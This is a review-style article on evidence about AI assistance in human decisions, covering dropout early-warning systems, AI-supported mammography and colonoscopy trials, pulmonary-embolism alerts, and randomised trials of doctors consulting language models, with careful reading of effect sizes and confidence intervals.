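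Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels affected graduation by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These pupils are almost identical apart from their label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff is probably due to the label. Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it. The 95% interval ran from a 2-point decrease to an 11.6-point increase, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cutoff, including those at the highest risk.

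Two randomised trials in American high schools tested early-warning systems together with staff who followed up on the pupils flagged. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) compared 37 schools that adopted a system with 36 that carried on as usual. After a year, 10% of pupils in the first group were chronically absent, against 14% in the other, and 21% had failed a course, against 26%. In both groups, 14% were behind on the credits they needed to graduate. The trial ended too early to measure graduation. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* covered 41 schools. The treatment, which included a half-time member of staff to run the system, reduced chronic absence but had no significant effect on average attendance or credits earned.

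Neither trial can separate the effect of the predictions from that of the extra attention, but a much larger trial in Guatemala could. For *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021) randomly divided 4,000 primary schools into four equal groups. One group carried on as usual. In the other three, principals and sixth-grade teachers got a half-day of training on how to help pupils move on to secondary school. Two of these groups also got a list of the pupils a statistical model had flagged as likely to drop out, and one of those two got monthly reminders as well.

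The model correctly identified 82% of the sixth-graders who would drop out within a year. School staff had flagged fewer than 5% in an existing reporting scheme, but each flag brought extra paperwork, which gave them a reason to flag few pupils.

Yet the list made no detectable difference to the overall dropout rate. Dropout fell by 1.5 percentage points with training alone, 1.1 with training and the list, and 1.3 with training, the list and reminders. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The programme as a whole was worthwhile, since it cost less than $3 per pupil and cut a dropout rate of about 36% by 1.3 points. But most of the benefit seems to have come from training staff in what to do, and very little from the list of pupils to help.

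### Why an accurate prediction may not help

Predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless someone acts, for example by providing tutoring or financial support, as *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. In 2014–15, about half of the American high schools with early-warning systems reported only limited coordination between those systems and their other services.

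A risk score also doesn't show why a pupil is at risk. One pupil may miss school to look after a younger brother and another because classmates bully her, and both may get the same score. A teacher has to find out which action suits each pupil, as she does when a dashboard shows that a pupil is struggling but not the reason.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated at highest risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the other group. They argue that help which raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. Targeting schools would also be simpler, and would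 allow remedies, such as smaller classes, that can't be given to one pupil alone.

This argument depends on help raising the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead enabled a fixed share of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so, individual scores would produce about a fifth more graduates, because there are 39 such pupils per 100 in one group and 32 in the other. Targeting by school also overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge. But their main point is convincing for Wisconsin, where five of more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of all dropouts. The state does not need a model with 40 inputs to find those schools. They warn against assuming the same of places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

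### Unequal errors

A system that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate for one group of pupils than for another. In the Dytective data, dyslexia was 4.7 times as common in one native-language group as in the other. Sudha and Murali found that four demographic facts predicted dyslexia almost as well as all 192 measures from the games. When a model used those facts, false alarms were twelve times as common in one language group as in the other. The model had partly learned the demographic makeup of the dataset, so a school with a different mix of pupils would get misleading flags. Developers can find this problem only if they compare errors between groups. Bakhti and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of ordinary screening tools, and none reported the ethnicity of the children flagged.

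Wisconsin's scores underestimated nearly all pupils' chances of graduating on time, especially those of White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance, the system estimated about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for others. Although the scores were more accurate for pupils who weren't White, a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have offered help to White pupils before others at equal risk.

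Whether it is worse to be flagged or overlooked depends on what happens to flagged pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thinks her schools probably saw her as high risk, objected to the labels: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." A group with too few flags loses out if flagged pupils get a tutor, but a group with too many is harmed if flagged pupils get only lower expectations.

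People's judgements can also be unequal, and a prediction may help. Before the Guatemalan trial, principals named boys as at risk about one and a half times as often as girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. In schools that got only the training, dropout fell by 3.2 percentage points among boys and did not fall among girls. In schools that also got the list, the estimated reduction was the same for boys and girls. The estimates for girls are imprecise, but they suggest that the list led staff to help some girls they would otherwise have overlooked.

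## Do clinicians find more disease when AI marks an image or video?

Unlike a dropout score, software that analyses medical images can show its user where to look, by outlining a spot on a mammogram or framing a growth in live video. In trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, clinicians who used such software usually found more disease. It is much less certain how much of the additional disease would ever have harmed anyone.

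### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's public breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. For the half without AI, two radiologists read every examination, as usual. For the other half, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests.

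| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening (95% interval 9% to 51%). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

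The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, mainly because the sorting rule sent about 90% of examinations to one reader instead of two. That change alone would reduce the number of readings by about 45%.

The trial can't show whether radiologists found more cancers because the marks drew their attention to the right place or because they looked harder at examinations that the software had rated as high-risk. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers are now running the same software on the other group's mammograms to compare how radiologists did with and without AI on examinations with similar scores.

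### Why "12% fewer" overstates the result

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive. They were the trial's main outcome because screening might miss more cancers when software replaces most second readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, a 12% lower rate with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. If the two ways of reading were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about four trials out of ten.

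The trial tested whether reading with AI was non-inferior, meaning that it raised the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%, a margin chosen in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval was just below that margin. So Sweden can cut its reading work by almost half without a large rise in interval cancers. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Many reports presented the trial's 12% difference in interval cancers as a fall. Lund University, where the trial's leader works, announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" under a headline about fewer missed cases. Burge (2026), in *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate*, says that women who had an AI-assisted mammogram were 12% less likely to get a breast cancer diagnosis in the following years. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*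 (2026), a radiologist from outside the trial also treated the 12% as a real and clinically relevant improvement. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the difference nonsignificant.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description. All three differences favor the AI group, but by a rough calculation even the largest would arise by chance about one time in ten.

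### What became of the extra cancers

The rise in sensitivity, unlike the fall in interval cancers, was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of diagnosed cancers, meaning those found at screening plus interval cancers, that were found at screening, because undiagnosed cancers could not be counted. Each extra cancer found at screening therefore raises sensitivity, even if it would never have caused harm. If both groups had had the same rate of interval cancers, 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%.

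In a group of about 53,000 women, radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment she didn't need. Doctors can't tell which cancers are overdiagnosed.

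Researchers can estimate how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed by following both groups for longer. If the AI led to earlier diagnoses, the women screened without it should have more cancers found at their next screening, and the totals should move closer together. If the difference persists, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Allegretto reports that the MASAI team plans to study the next screening round.

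The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel already thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, because overdiagnosis is a particular worry with cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter, especially in older women, so the follow-up is still needed.

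The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer either. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval-cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". If she is right, the result makes a large rise in deaths unlikely, but it isn't good evidence of a fall, because the trial didn't establish a fall in interval cancers.

### Other breast-screening programmes

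Non-randomised studies have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In the German programme, where the AI alerted radiologists after they had passed a suspicious examination, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In such studies, other differences between the groups or periods may explain part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown an increase in detection.

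A software update can also change which examinations get a second reader. *Performance across different versions* applied an older and a newer version of one AI model to past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two readers. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update would barely change how many of those get a second reader.

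Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in mammography screening, and some clinics in the United States and Hungary use it too. In Britain, a trial called EDITH will compare different AI tools across 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

### Marking polyps during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. The most important polyps to find are adenomas, benign growths that can slowly turn into cancer. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of tiny or flat ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. AI software analyses the video as the camera moves and draws a frame around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then looks more closely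 and decides whether to remove it.

In early trials, endoscopists found adenomas in many more patients when they used AI software. In one trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez describes, they found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they didn't. The increase came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

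The average gain across later research is smaller. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of more than 30,000 people in which endoscopists found adenomas in 36.7% of patients without the software and 44.7% with it. The share with an advanced growth, meaning cancer or an adenoma more likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. For every 1,000 patients, endoscopists with the software found adenomas in 80 more people but advanced growths in only 12 more. By that estimate, about 85% of the extra patients had only less dangerous growths.

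Most small adenomas never become cancer, but doctors can't reliably tell which ones will, so they remove them all and often schedule the next colonoscopy sooner. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, 2026) tested computer-assisted colonoscopy on 1,356 people in Taiwan, in hospitals where endoscopists already found many adenomas. Detection was no worse with the software, but it rose significantly only in an exploratory analysis of people whose stool test had been positive. Tiny adenomas accounted for most of that increase, and finding them led to more frequent follow-up.

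Experienced endoscopists may gain little from AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial with 914 patients and ten endoscopists, all with more than ten years' experience. The endoscopists found adenomas in 34.5% of patients when they used the AI software and 32.9% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

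Results may also differ between products. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Three systems increased the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 15% to 26%, and two of them may help doctors spot sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* cites another pooled analysis, also of 48 trials, which found no significant improvement in detecting these lesions or advanced adenomas with any system.

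Experts who reviewed the same evidence have given different advice. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against the software, because the evidence about cancers and deaths is of very low certainty. A panel convened by *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, worked with the AGA on the evidence review but recommended against the software (The Hospitalist, 2025). The two groups disagree mainly about how to weigh a probable increase in procedures against an uncertain reduction in cancer. Endoscopists who use the software may also get worse at finding polyps without it, a risk that a later section covers.

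### Lung clots: a rollout without a control group

Trials usually last a few months, so they reveal little about how clinicians use AI marks after years of practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed an American hospital system that introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. To find one, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for a dark gap in a bright blood vessel. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites adopted the software between August 2019 and July 2022.

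When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert and a key image with the suspicious region highlighted. But the typical radiologist received nearly all alerts after opening the scan, so the software served mainly as a second check.

Radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of the scans where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them so carefully. Fear of being blamed for a missed clot could also have made them less willing to reject a flag. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure whether the radiologist or the software was right.

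Second scans within 30 days give a little more information, but fewer than 4% of all patients had one. When the radiologist had rejected the software's positive flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on 31% of second scans and both found none on 65%. A clot on the second scan doesn't prove that the first rejection was wrong, because a new clot can form between scans.

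Radiologists diagnosed clots in about the same share of scans before the software arrived (10.1%) as after (10.3%). The study therefore gives no direct evidence that they found more disease, although doctors may have been ordering scans for patients who were less likely to have a clot, which would hide an improvement in detection.

Each radiologist read an average of 10.4 of these scans per month, up from 5.3, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI improved workflow without harming patients. That is possible, but the hospitals' monthly number of scans had been rising since 2013, well before they had the software. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, and the three largest sites adopted the software only a few months before the COVID-19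 pandemic.

The unchanged death rate is weak evidence that the AI is safe or that it has no benefit, because about nine in ten scans showed no clot. Suppose the AI helped radiologists find clots in two more patients per 1,000, and treatment cut those patients' risk of dying from 30% to 10%. That would save four lives per 10,000 patients, too few to notice when about 500 in every 10,000 die within 30 days.

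An observational rollout like this is good evidence about behaviour. After five years, for example, some radiologists still rejected about half of the positive flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The rollout can't show that the AI caused the changes in workload or deaths, but the sites adopted the software at different times, so researchers can compare those that had it with those still waiting. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to do this, and to use the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

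### Why a mark may help

Sánchez suggests that marks help because the task is narrow and a mark is quick to check. Much of reading a mammogram is searching, and a radiologist can miss a small cancer that she would recognise if someone pointed to it. Once the software marks it, she can judge it with skills she already has. If the mark is wrong, she loses a few seconds. By contrast, checking a complete diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one.

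*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this checking takes in a British study of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Staff first read every mammogram twice without seeing the AI's results. When the AI recommended recalling a woman they had decided not to recall, two or three of them looked at her images again with the suspicious region marked. This happened for 1,345 women.

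| Time spent on the second look | Women | Recalled | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. The reviews took about 12 hours, estimated from the midpoint of each time band, so each person taking part spent roughly an hour per extra cancer. The reviewers rejected 96% of the AI's recommendations. In just over half of those rejections, an earlier mammogram showed that the marked area hadn't changed noticeably.

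So a tool with many false alarms can still be useful if people can dismiss them quickly. But the reviewers may also have dismissed some real cancers. Three years of follow-up with the women will help show how many, but those results aren't available yet.

Marks may affect how clinicians judge suspicious areas, as well as helping to find them. In four of the 11 extra cancers, staff had already reviewed the case again after the two routine readings and decided against recall. At least some of them had probably noticed something suspicious, and the AI's result may have led them to judge it differently.

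A missing mark is much harder to check, because the radiologist has to search the whole image to confirm that the software hasn't overlooked a cancer. Marks are supposed to make that search easier. The 97% agreement on lung scans without a flag may mean that the software was nearly always right, or that radiologists searched those scans less carefully. In experiments described in a later section, missing and misleading marks led mammogram readers to make mistakes.

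A doctor can't tell from a quick look whether a finding matters. An endoscopist can see within seconds that the frame on the screen contains a polyp, but not whether that polyp would have become cancer in 20 years. Quick checking could therefore explain why clinicians find more with AI, even if many of the extra findings don't benefit the patient.

The explanation fits the results, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis. A direct test would show some radiologists marked images and others the same images with a written conclusion, using equally accurate software for both groups.

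### What the AI would have done alone

None of the mammography and colonoscopy trials described here had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. MASAI isn't a pure test of augmentation, because most examinations in the AI group had one human reader instead of the two used in the other group.

An AI-alone group would make little sense in a colonoscopy study, since someone has to steer the camera and remove the polyps. A mammography study could include one, but some women would then go without further tests only because the software had classified their images as normal.

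The Aberdeen study hints at what radiologists add. At the threshold used there, the AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, while 4.5% were recalled after routine reading. Without human review, about three times as many women would have had an anxious wait for more tests. But the researchers chose a sensitive threshold because they knew people would review the results, so the comparison is unfair to the AI.

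Researchers can compare AI with human readers at lower cost by using past mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in the British study of Google's system, the AI alone flagged a quarter of the cancers that had appeared between screenings. It caught signs that the original readers had missed or dismissed. However, women whom only the AI flagged had no immediate biopsy, so a cancer that stayed hidden throughout the 39-month follow-up would count as a false alarm. To find those cancers, researchers would have to recall and examine women based on the AI's recommendation alone.

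## Do doctors diagnose better when they consult a language model?

A radiologist can check an outlined spot in seconds, but a language model given a patient's notes produces much more for the doctor to check, usually a list of possible diseases with reasons for and against each. Researchers mostly test whether consulting a model helps by giving doctors vignettes, or written cases. They let some doctors consult a model, give the others only the usual resources, and grade everyone's answers. Some of these trials show no gain, and others show a very large one.

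### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

Much of this research responds to a surprising result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use Google and medical reference sites, and had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training.

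For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases directly, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

These are percentages of the available marks, not of correct diagnoses. Of the 19 marks for each case, 15 were for the three possible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A doctor who recognised the disease at once but wrote little about the alternatives would lose marks, whereas a language model completes every part of the answer. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from fuller answers rather than better judgement.

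After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. A gain as large as GPT-4's own 16-point lead over the unaided doctors is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of five points is quite possible. The researchers planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, so it would often miss a smaller one. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0).

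The trial is good evidence that doctors given a chatbot in 2023, with no training, performed much worse than the chatbot could alone. It doesn't prove that language models don't help doctors, although people often cite it as proof.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may not have known how to prompt GPT-4. The doctors may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) describe a later analysis of doctors' chat logs that gives little support to the prompting explanation. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summary or typed short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

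### Deciding what to do next

The same group of researchers got a more favourable result when they tested doctors on managing patients. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, they randomly assigned 92 doctors to answer questions about five cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors received information in stages, as they would on a ward, and weighed tests and treatments. According to Barone and colleagues, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case.

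The extra time makes the gain harder to interpret. The doctors may have spent it checking GPT-4's answers or thinking harder about the patient, and two more minutes of thought might have raised their scores without any AI. A control group that had to spend the same time on each case would help separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of the extra time.

The true gains from using a language model may be the same for diagnosis and management, since the intervals from the two trials overlap between about 3 and 8 points. Models could still help more with management, because management questions often have several acceptable answers and a model's list of things to consider can easily add a mark or two.

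### A chatbot built for second opinions

If the doctors in the first trial did poorly because they had only a general chatbot, a better design should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 and tested the resulting system on 70 American doctors, using the first trial's six cases and marking scheme. The system analysed each case, then produced a table showing where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss any of this with the system.

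The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first using their usual resources. The second group then pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and kept or revised them.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who first answered with only the usual resources scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. No group worked without AI throughout, so there is no way to tell how much of that rise the doctors would have gained just by going back over the case.

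Everett and colleagues report a median score of 90% for the AI alone. Its average was 87%, so the doctors who saw its analysis before doing their own scored within about two points of that average.

The order made little difference to the total score. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher (interval 1.7 lower to 7.6 higher), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), but this was a secondary result and needs repeating.

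One explanation is that advice persuades doctors more when they haven't yet settled on a diagnosis. That raises scores when the AI is usually right, as it was here, but would lower them if it were often wrong. Another is that the AI's opinion was less independent when it went second. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it hadn't. A list that mostly repeats the doctor's diagnoses is little help to a doctor who has overlooked the right disease. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers.

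When doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. The system also made smaller mistakes. It left out the table comparing the two analyses in 10% of these second-opinion cases, and it told one doctor that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) had a fever, which the doctor noticed and corrected.

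Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to their design, because GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in the earlier trial. But 39% of the doctors in the new trial used a language model at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. The new trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of a year's experience with chatbots.

### Three trials with larger gains

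*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports one of the largest differences between doctors with and without a model, from a trial in Pakistan. All 60 doctors first took an AI course that covered the uses and limits of language models. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen half access to a model. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

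The researchers conclude that doctors need AI education, but the trial doesn't test this. Both groups took the course, so the difference between them shows the effect of access to the model among trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much from it. To find out, researchers would have to train only some of the doctors, then give a model to half of the trained doctors and half of the untrained ones.

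*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Three quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered each case, saw a suggestion GPT-5 had produced in advance, then answered again. Their final three diagnoses included the right one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

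Because the participants answered twice, the researchers could see what accounted for the remaining 20 points. In 178 cases, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. These participants made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, much like the radiologists who kept overruling correct software on knee scans.

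In the AI group, 25.4% of the first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the other group. This could be chance, or participants who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first attempt. The gain from AI appears to be 32 points when measured from those first answers, but 20 points when measured by comparing the two groups, which is more reliable.

In the third trial, medical students with a language model were right more often than students without one or the model alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*) gave 68 German students three cases of diseases that affect the joints and immune system. Half of the students used GPT-4o as well as ordinary resources. Those students named the right disease in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students without the model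 and 71.6% for the model alone.

Each group gave only 102 answers, and the lead over the model comes down to six of them. The result looks less impressive when the cases are separated:

| Correct diagnoses | Students without GPT-4o | Students with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 19 of 34 | 18 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| The other two cases | 14 of 68 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |

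On two of the three cases, students using GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o would have done alone. They did better than it overall because of the third case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4o usually diagnosed her with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease. Before seeing its answer, 25 of the 34 students had the right diagnosis. Afterwards only 18 did, and 13 had chosen the childhood disease. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the disease and kept their original answer.

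The students finished ahead of the model because of the third case, but consulting the model made them do worse on that case. With a different third case, they might easily have finished behind the model. The cases also came from a public teaching website, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them.

### Faster but no more accurate

Some of the same German researchers ran ALLIANCE, a trial with practising doctors. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in August 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a language model product certified for sale in Europe for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rare or difficult cases, and that only about a quarter specialised in rheumatology.

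The doctors' top diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. Doctors with Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, while those without it averaged 206 seconds.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds the doctors' accuracy before they consulted anything. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary searching. Without the search group, Prof. Valmed would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points, even though ordinary searching produced a similar gain.

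Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the ALLIANCE doctors who used it were consulting a source no more accurate than doctors with a search engine. This null result therefore has a different explanation from the one in Goh and colleagues' trial, where doctors had a much better source of answers but failed to benefit from it. With three diagnoses allowed instead of one, the right disease appeared on 49.2% of lists with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

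Doctors who used Prof. Valmed saved nearly two minutes per case without losing accuracy, which is a benefit as long as their extra confidence doesn't lead them to order fewer tests. They were overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% in their diagnoses when 33% were right. Yesil Science describes the outcome as an acceleration of "confident mistakes", but the other doctors were also overconfident and made about as many mistakes.

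### Why the results differ

The table compares the diagnostic trials. The last column shows how far doctors' scores moved towards the model's own score when they used it. Scores in the first four rows are the share of marks earned, and scores in the last three are the share of answers with the right diagnosis, so the two groups aren't comparable.

| Trial and users | AI and how they used it | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
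|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: general doctors | GPT-4, open chat | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues: general doctors | Customised GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues: general doctors | Customised GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Pakistan: AI-trained doctors | Language model, consulted as they wished | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
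| Bentegeac and colleagues: mostly kidney specialists | GPT-5, prepared suggestion | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Roemer and colleagues: medical students | GPT-4o, standard prompt, then chat | 32% | 78% | 72% | Over 100% |
| ALLIANCE: hospital doctors, mixed specialties | Prof. Valmed | 35% | 33% | 33% | No gap |

The gap between how well the doctors and the model diagnose on their own explains much of the difference between these results. In ALLIANCE there was no gap to close. The Pakistani doctors and the German students scored low without AI, so a capable model could help them a lot. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a large improvement, since the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study also had one and closed very little of it.

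The interface might explain the contrast between the first two trials. The strength of the model can't, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Everett and colleagues' doctors and the kidney specialists received an organised analysis of the whole case, and the students had to enter the full case with a standard prompt and repeat the step if they left something out. Goh and colleagues' doctors could ask GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked. But doctors in the management trial also had ordinary access to GPT-4, and their scores rose. A direct test would give doctors the same model and cases, with an open chat for half of them and a complete analysis for the rest, but none of these trials did that.

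Doctors with more chatbot experience may also benefit more, but the evidence for this is weak. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who used language models more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. The interval for the first group ran from a 7-point loss to a 16-point gain, so its estimated gain could easily be noise. Bentegeac and colleagues found no sign that frequent users benefited more.

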